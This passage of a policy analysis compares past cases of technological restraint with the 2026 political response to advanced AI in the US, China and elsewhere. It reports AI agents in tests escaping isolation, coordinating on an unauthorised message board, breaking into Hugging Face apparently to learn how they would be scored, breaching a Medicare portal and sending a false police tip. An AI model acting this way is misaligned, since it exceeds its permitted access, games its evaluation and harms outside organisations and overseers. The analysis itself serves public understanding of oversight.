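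| Case | Who warned | From warning to shared rules | Cost of restraint | Did rivals comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, 1974 | 2 years, starting with American guidelines | Months of research, safer laboratories | During the pause, yes; Soviet weapons scientists later used the methods in secret |
| Ozone layer | Chemists, 1974 | 13 years | Moderate, since industry could find substitutes | Mostly |
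| Biological weapons | Scientists and the British government, by 1968 | 4 years | Low for a nuclear power | No; the Soviet Union cheated for almost 20 years |
| Climate change | Scientists, 1965 | 32 years | High | Partly; several large emitters had no target or dropped out |
| Autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | No binding rules after 14 years | High for armies that expect to rely on them | No shared rules to keep |

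Responses were slowest in the two cases where governments would have had to give up something they thought they needed. This explains the delays better than late recognition does, because somebody gave a clear early warning in all five cases. The American and Chinese governments also tend to see advanced AI as something they need.

But speed isn't a good measure of success. Governments agreed on the biological weapons ban in only four years, partly because they left out the difficult question of how to check that countries were complying.

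### How blinding lasers became unacceptable

Governments have banned at least one new weapon before armies came to depend on it. In October 1995 they outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently. The campaign for the ban illustrates the "norm life cycle", a theory that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998.

The cycle has three stages. In the first, committed campaigners persuade a group of states to accept a norm, usually with the help of an established organisation. The second stage is a cascade, in which other governments join quickly because they want to fit in and be well thought of. It begins at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Some states' acceptance matters more than others', because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. In the third stage, people internalise the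 norm and stop arguing about it. Votes for women followed this pattern. The first twenty countries took more than 80 years to adopt them, from 1848 to 1930, and about 48 more countries did so in the next twenty years.

Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* how the protocol came about. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986. A few states wanted the weapons, and most of the others thought they were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed.

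Most governments remained indifferent to lasers designed to blind soldiers. They were preparing a conference on landmines, and lasers got onto the agenda only because Sweden insisted. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed one. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was legal.

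That spring a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The weapons no longer looked like science fiction. Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. On 1 September the Pentagon changed its policy and backed a ban on lasers specifically designed to blind. Governments adopted the ban six weeks later. SIPRI records that they had not finished their landmine talks, which were the main business of the conference.

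The theory fits the early years well. The tipping point is harder to identify, since 25 countries were only about 14% of the UN's members at the time. The US government's change of position seems to have mattered most, and it took less than eight months once there were products to cite as evidence. A government can apparently ignore a warning for nine years and still move fast when the danger becomes concrete. But the campaigners had already done the medical research and drafted the wording, so the politicians had something ready to adopt.

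The norm against blinding lasers has held up well. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) found that no state had ever used the weapons in armed conflict. However, Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier during the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Red Cross considered him one of the first known victims. Yet the Red Cross said in a press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), that states had outlawed the weapon before anyone deployed it. An ordinary military laser, such as a rangefinder, might have caused the injury.

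Armies also gave up very little. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, temporarily dazzle people or kill them. The ban does not cover blindness that these lasers cause by accident.

Countries can also abandon norms they have internalised. More than 120 countries signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after campaigners gave up on reaching consensus and negotiated it elsewhere. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

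### What makes restraint likely

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is workable. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they think it is, and military value usually matters most. For example, governments gave up poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible.

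A weapon's usefulness doesn't by itself determine whether armies use it. Gas is useful because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most armies still don't use it, partly because they expect the other side to use it in return. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime far more than law does. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to whether states kept it.

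Limits on weapons must be clear to work, and total bans have usually done better than rules about when a weapon may be used. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities but allowed some uses of both, and the permitted uses expanded in wartime. The American-Soviet missile treaties worked despite their complicated rules, probably because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

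Each state also has to be able to see whether the others are complying, though not necessarily through inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the largest warships, had no verification provisions, perhaps because battleships are hard to build in secret.

Rules for new technologies are also hard to write because officials have to guess how the technology will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend rules based on a weapon's purpose, like the laser ban, rather than on technical details that may change. This advice is less helpful for preventing loss of control of AI than for restricting weapons, because no developer intends to lose control.

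Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* held up the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. In reply, Crootof combined her own list of conditions for a successful ban with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, and found that only one of the twelve resulting conditions, pressure from campaigners, favoured banning autonomous weapons. Two obstacles are that these weapons can work where people could not survive or react in time, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether a human was in control. The result in Geneva 11 years later is what she would have predicted. The 98 supporters are about half of the UN's members, but they don't include the United States or Russia.

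Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military uses of AI to a nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise, but they think narrower limits may be possible. Their main conditions for such limits can also be applied, more speculatively, to a limit on frontier models.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes, since other lasers do a similar job | No | No, if officials are right about the stakes |
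| Clear line | Yes | No agreed definition | Not yet |
| Few countries needed | Several were doing research | No, many can build armed drones | Yes for now, mainly the United States and China |
| Compliance others can see | Partly, since victims would be evidence | Hardly | Disputed |

Of the conditions that favor restraint, frontier models come closest to meeting the one that few countries be involved. Two governments could settle most of the matter, as two did with long-range missiles, but only while other countries and downloadable models remain well behind. Low military value is the most important condition and the hardest to change. Governments would have to decide that a system is less useful as a weapon if they can't control it.

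### How much can these cases tell us?

The sample is small and not random, since Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol are famous for going well and climate change for going badly. If we count the first two as successes and the other three cases as failures, the success rate is two in five. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%.

Larger collections of cases have their own bias. Grace's examples of restraint prove that it is possible but don't show how common it is. Scharre and Lamberth include failures, but only where someone tried to control a weapon, and they acknowledge that states mostly compete without arms control.

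Judgements about military value can be circular too. Once armies abandon a weapon they stop improving it, so it later looks as though it was never much use. In 1969 American officials thought biological weapons had little value, while Soviet officials, looking at much the same science, built an enormous programme.

Few of these cases were races in which falling behind looked dangerous. Countries did not see a rival's CFCs as a military threat. The Washington Naval Treaty may be the best non-nuclear example of rivals stopping a race already under way. The rivals mainly wanted to save money, and warships were easy to count. But the treaty lasted only until 1936, after Japan had decided to leave. This suggests that rivals can agree to stop a race, but that their agreement may not survive long when one of them becomes more ambitious.

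The deeper disagreement is over which past cases AI should be compared to, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. The record is hopeful if AI is like ozone depletion, but if it is like autonomous weapons, governments may still be negotiating the wording of an agreement when advanced AI arrives.

Some AI safety researchers have debated whether governments' handling of dangerous virus research suggests how they will handle AI. Governments kept funding research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even after Covid-19. Pessimists argue that ending this funding would be much easier than controlling AI, so there is little reason to expect governments to control AI if they couldn't do this. Their example became weaker in May 2025, when Trump ordered an end to federal funding for the most dangerous work in countries such as China, and a pause at home until the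 government had written new rules. However, the order came more than five years after the pandemic began.

The American government's controls on selling advanced chips to China don't show that it worries about loss of control, because their purpose is to slow a rival down. People often cite them as evidence that the government already treats AI differently, since the controls were costly and disruptive and it had done nothing on that scale about viruses. The controls have also been inconsistent. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Trump dropped a ban on one type of chip after personal lobbying by the head of Nvidia, which makes it.

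Another reply is that governments respond to threats to themselves. The pandemic was terrible for people, but it arguably left governments with more power than before, so they had little reason of their own to fear the research. AI could threaten governments themselves, either through a rival or by escaping their control, and on this view they will certainly react. That reaction may not help, because a government that feels threatened by a rival's AI may build its own faster.

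## Did the warnings of 2026 change American policy?

American politicians paid far more attention to the dangers of advanced AI after a series of incidents in 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no binding safety rules for frontier models. Two theories from political science can help readers judge whether this is a failure to adapt or an early stage of adapting.

### What a shock can do

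In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He described three "streams" that flow mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes in who holds office. When the three meet, what Kingdon called a policy window opens, and major change becomes possible. Windows soon close because attention moves on, nobody has a workable proposal, or people feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

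In work from the late 1990s, Thomas Birkland studied shocks that can open a window for policy change, such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials or companies to manage the news.

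The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a classic case. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, largely because members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Seventeen months after the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place.

The theories make similar predictions about a warning shot from AI.

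| | Kingdon | Birkland |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rises, then fades unless something renews it | Rises fastest if everyone learns of the harm at once |
| Proposals | Mostly ones that people had already drafted | Groups that already wanted change use the event, and their opponents play it down |
| Binding law | Only if a workable proposal and willing leaders are available in time | More likely if an organised group is pressing for it |

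Neither theory predicts that a warning shot will produce a law, so the lack of a law can't refute them. They would be hard to defend if the incidents had not increased attention at all, or if Congress had quickly passed a strict law that its leaders and the president opposed.

### Where policy stood before the incidents

The strictest American rules on AI concerned exports. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and a year later it closed some loopholes. Trump loosened the controls. He dropped the ban on one weaker chip, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger one, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

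Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order. His July 2025 plan depended on removing regulations that the White House thought were slowing AI down, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025).

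The administration also wanted a federal override of state AI laws. Congress was reluctant at first, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

California and New York had meanwhile passed the country's first laws on frontier models. California's, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

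Congress was already working on AI legislation before the summer's best-known incident. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) appeared on 8 June. Two days later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. So the incidents can't explain all the later bills or disagreements.

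### What happened, and who knew

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored. OpenAI published its account on 21 July.

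Meta reported another incident in early August. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Some of the affected organisations found out months later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), and the police complained of a two-month delay.

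These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were surprising and suggested that worse could happen, but they killed nobody, and the victims were scattered organisations with little in common. Developers also often knew about an incident well before the public did, which gave them some control over the timing of disclosure. This probably weakened the first shock. But a new disclosure every few weeks kept the subject in the news longer than a single accident would have.

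The delays also exposed a gap in California's law. The state treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not have to be reported under that heading.

Congress did not react strongly to the July break-in at first. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, had planned to work on AI legislation before the August recess, but Cruz cancelled the session to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congressional activity surged in September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Several new bipartisan efforts began in the week after those warnings (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

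It is hard to separate the effect of the insiders' warnings from that of the break-in, because Congress was away in August and might have reacted to the break-in sooner had it been in session. But the insiders seem to have helped politicians understand what the break-in meant. Politicians could easily have seen the hacked platform as one more cybersecurity story if people who had built the systems had not told them it was part of a larger danger.

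### The September bills

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills most relevant to strategic risk varied greatly in what they would require.

| Proposal | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Representatives Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; federal override of state laws on AI development for three years |
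| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Republican and Democratic senators) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Lieu-Moran bill (Democratic and Republican representatives) | Powerful models must have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft (two Republican senators and a Democrat) | Developers must design against catastrophic risks; the government can block a release; federal override |
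| Warner-Schatz bill (Democratic senators) | A new AI Safety Board sets enforceable standards and sees models before release |
| Sanders proposal (independent senator) | A ban on superintelligence |

Most of these ideas predated the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar were building on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal used the incidents to push their existing bill, as Birkland would expect. In a letter that Solender obtained, they asked for a vote and wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about what agents could do.

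The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had the best chance of passing because Thune controls the Senate's schedule. It would have made a big change by giving developers of the most capable models a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Under one option, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company whose model the government blocked could have gone to federal court.

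The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the midterms. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and that Cruz said he was frustrated and any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the election.

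One dispute was about who should run the safety tests. Stan reports that Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Another dispute was about the federal override. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed an override if the federal standard was too weak. The override in the Frontier Act had also made that bill unpopular with some safety advocates.

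Republican leaders publicly dismissed the danger. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump calling the issue a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated and said companies could regulate themselves. Several senators said AI hardly came up at the Republicans' weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm.

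### Two answers on 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
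2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz objected. The two texts dealt with some of the same dangers in very different ways (Mascellino; Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

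| | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | Each company, while the firms meet to agree on best practices | A board in the Commerce Department, through enforceable standards |
| Government access before release | Not required | At least 45 days |
| Incident reports | To a committee of the company's own board | To the government within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
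| If a company breaks its word | No penalty | The board could enforce its standards |

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that a committee of about ten people would monitor it and that he would appoint someone to oversee it. According to the same article, the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord covers.

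The accord could still do some good. A board that has to read an outside auditor's report may find it harder to ignore a problem, and a plaintiff could cite the accord as a standard that the company itself accepted. But the accord depends on executives acting on bad news. A few hours before Trump published it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the story broke during the chief executive's speech at a product launch. People inside OpenAI had apparently raised the alarm, but the company didn't have to tell anyone outside.

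Warner's bill would have helped with that. Under it, the American government would probably have learned of the Medicare breach within one month instead of three. But the bill did not yet have a number, and a request for unanimous consent is often a way to make an opponent object in public. Cruz objected for reasons that a supporter of regulation could take seriously. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said that Congress should not legislate hastily. His objection shows that there was no consensus, but not how many senators would have voted for the bill.

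The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Sacks's reading would help close a policy window in one of the ways Kingdon described, by letting people feel they have dealt with the problem. Johnson seemed to agree with Sacks. Outside the White House, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating.

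### From the accord to December

Democrats kept making proposals in the autumn. A House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and a plan by the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee would address catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Campaigners also launched Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

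On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

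The state's case seems more likely to succeed, because it concerns something that has already happened. A judge would need far more confidence to halt an industry over harms that may never occur. A win for California could still change behaviour across the industry, since every developer would learn that it might have to pay for what its agents do during tests. Courts can act without the president's agreement, but they are slow, and the two cases were only weeks old by early December.

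The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but that the result may still be a turning point for the industry. Investors seem to have agreed. Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the vote, though investors may have been worrying about taxes or competition law as well as AI safety.

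Most Americans tell pollsters they favour regulating AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But a politician can agree with the 91% and still vote against every bill in the table, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban and the question did not mention any drawbacks.

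Members of the next Congress planned both laws and institutions. Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, two Democrats and a Republican, were starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee of both houses, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. A joint committee could build the long-term expertise that Congress now lacks. However, the government owned the atomic industry, so the 1946 committee had much more to oversee than a committee on private AI companies would.

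Chip controls were also under debate again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips into China, according to an Associated Press headline. The AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) followed a day later. Slotkin had called for a chip ban along with a pause in AI development. Amodei argued for stricter controls for a different reason, which was that slowing China down would allow democracies to go more slowly too. On that view, export controls could make restraint at home easier, but only if the government used the extra time for safety.

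None of the bills in the table had become law. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January unless the outgoing members passed them in their last few weeks.

### How well did the theories do?

Kingdon's theory fits this record well. The problem became urgent, and there were plenty of proposals, many of them drafted before the Hugging Face break-in became known. The political stream was missing. Two of the three leaders whose agreement mattered most, Trump and Johnson, opposed new rules, and the third, Thune, could not reach a deal. This outcome was predictable, which matters because a critic could say that Kingdon's streams explain any result after the event. In June, before the break-in, the White House was already saying that the government should work with innovators and "not stifle them". Anyone applying the theory that month would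 have forecast more bills but no binding federal law in 2026.

Kingdon's theory fits the policy stream less well. He expects specialists to converge gradually on a few workable ideas. In September 2026 Congress had a choice between a ban, a licensing power, a testing programme, an off switch and a duty to publish, and supporters of each could reasonably think that the others missed the point. Supporters of the campaign against blinding lasers, by contrast, had agreed on one sentence by the time governments were ready to act. AI poses many more dangers than a laser does, so the disagreement may have been unavoidable. But it let leaders who did not want a law praise the general idea without having to oppose a particular text that everyone else supported.

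Birkland's theory explains why attention peaked in September rather than July, if the staggered disclosures blunted the first shock. It also suggests why attention shifted so easily to other subjects. When the Senate entered its last week before the election, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). People in particular towns know that data centres raise their bills, but no group has yet been harmed by loss of control.

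### Why did no binding law follow?

The president's opposition is the simplest explanation, but it fits the House better than the Senate. Johnson decides what the House votes on, and his public statements closely followed Trump's. In the Senate, Thune was negotiating over a power to block models, which Trump would presumably have disliked. The Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", and Hawley called for compulsory testing before release. Still, a senator who expects a veto has little reason to make painful compromises, so a president can stop a bill long before it reaches his desk.

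On 14 September Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Fifteen days later he signed a document that lists biological and chemical risks and calls on companies to stop their models from hacking. Public alarm, or the incidents themselves, apparently moved him from denial to asking for voluntary measures.

Competition with China featured in nearly every argument against regulation. Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, and Trump said on the day of the accord that the race had no "second place". This would be a serious objection to a long pause, but it is a weak one to most of the bills Congress was considering. Reporting an incident within 30 days takes a few hours of a company's time. Showing the government a model 45 days before release could use up half of the American lead if that lead is only three months, but developers already spend time testing models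 before release and could do both at once. The delay would also apply only to release, so the company could still use the model internally to help build the next one.

Trump himself weakened the argument further when he said on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot". A country that far ahead could lose 45 days and still lead. Fear of China probably did more to justify a decision that leaders had already made than to cause it, though it may have swayed undecided members.

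The industry's influence is harder to judge because the companies disagreed with one another. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, thinks technology executives write their own rules and pay for the politicians who pass them, and he doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it". The accord fits that description, since Johnson presented it as a statement on behalf of the industry. Money also probably discouraged some members from speaking up before an election. But Amodei was publicly asking for strong legislation, and the industry's campaign groups did badly in November, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

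Some critics see self-interest in the companies' warnings as well. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly, and that the government could use existing laws instead of panicking. Trump similarly asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Suspicion of the companies can therefore lead people to oppose new rules as well as to support them. This may be one reason warnings from employees, who had less obvious reasons to exaggerate, had more effect.

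Another cause was a dispute over whether a federal standard should override state laws. Republicans would accept a standard only if it did, and many Democrats would accept an override only if the standard was strong. The same kind of dispute held up the oil-spill law for years. It would have made a deal difficult even with a neutral president and no Chinese competition.

Trump's opposition probably mattered most, followed by the dispute over state laws. The new Congress will partly test this, because Democrats will control the agenda in both houses. Trump's opposition was the main obstacle if bills pass and he vetoes them, but not if Democrats can't agree on a bill among themselves.

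Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, and it has already enacted AI provisions this way. On 1 January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, according to the notes to the federal code on CustomsMobile. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, but supporters of a safety rule might get it past him the same way, by attaching it to a bill that both parties need.

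### Is this just how long laws take?

Defenders of Congress can reply that it was too soon to expect a law. Only about four and a half months had passed between OpenAI's account of the break-in and early December, and members spent much of that time campaigning. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly. Solender adds that the two parties are most likely to cooperate in a crisis, citing the 2022 gun safety law as one example.

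Past shocks show how much the delay can vary.

| Shock | Federal law | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| School shooting in Uvalde, May 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | 1 month |
| Terrorist attacks of September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 6 weeks |
| Bankruptcy of Enron, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |
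| Cambridge Analytica data scandal, March 2018 | No general privacy law | More than 7 years |

The three laws that regulated companies took at least eight months, so on this evidence Congress was not unusually slow in 2026. But the table makes Congress look faster than it usually is, because most of its rows are famous cases in which a law eventually passed. If Congress fails to act soon after a disaster, the next opportunity can be years away. The table's quickest law followed the shooting in Uvalde, but the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School had killed more people. The Senate rejected the main gun bill four months after Sandy Hook, and Congress did not pass one for nearly ten years.

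The Cambridge Analytica scandal may be the closest parallel to the AI debate. It also involved technology companies, angry hearings, wide public support for regulation and a long argument over whether a federal law should override California's. The main difference is that AI keeps producing new incidents, so Congress may get more chances to legislate than it did with privacy.

Even the usual delay could be too long. If Congress takes as long as it did after the Enron bankruptcy, it will pass a law around March 2027. If it takes as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the law will come in December 2027, about three months after the deadline Hinton gave senators, and regulators will still have to write the detailed rules.

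## How have China, Europe and other governments responded?

China and the European Union both had binding rules on AI by December 2026. Most of China's rules cover services that companies offer to the public, while the EU's also cover the most capable models themselves. Britain could test frontier models but had no power to stop a release. Australia was planning new rules after an AI agent broke into a government portal there.

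| | Recognition | Capacity to measure | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National safety framework describes AI competing with people for control (2024) | Checks on services before launch, mainly on content | Yes, for AI services open to the public |
| European Union | Code of practice lists loss of control as a risk (2025) | AI Office can demand documents and access to models | Yes, for the most capable models, with fines since August 2026 |
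| United Kingdom | Hosted the 2023 Bletchley summit on catastrophic risks from AI | AI Security Institute tests frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| Australia | Signed the Bletchley summit's declaration | Announced a safety institute in 2025 | None specific to frontier models |

None of the four has publicly given up a desired AI capability because of the danger, or agreed with a rival on limits that both could verify.

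### China's rules for public services

China regulates AI through separate rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content rather than one comprehensive law, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the generative AI rules, which matter most for chatbots, a company must file its service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In January and February 2026, 48 new services were filed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. A national standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, many of which check for politically forbidden answers.

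These rules bind companies only when they give the public access to a model, so a developer doesn't have to file a model it keeps for its own use. Yet several of the worst incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests. Chinese regulators therefore look most closely at chatbots' answers about politics, and have much less control over unreleased models used to help build their successors.

In May 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued joint guidelines on AI agents that came closer to addressing strategic risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. The lawyer Sarah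 Zhao counts three regulatory developments that July, on AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI, and sees a shift from broad principles to detailed rules.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that the new clause on AI could prepare the way for more regulation. In Haynes Boone's translation, the clause promises state support for algorithms and computing power, along with stronger safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duties.

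On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (Caixin, *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026). Such standards could close the gap before public release. But the State Council, China's cabinet, had already listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and no law followed. The promise is therefore stronger evidence that the government recognizes the problem than that it will adopt new rules.

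### A warning in the Party's journal

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control well before the incidents of 2026. According to the Straits Times article, China's first national AI safety framework, published in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

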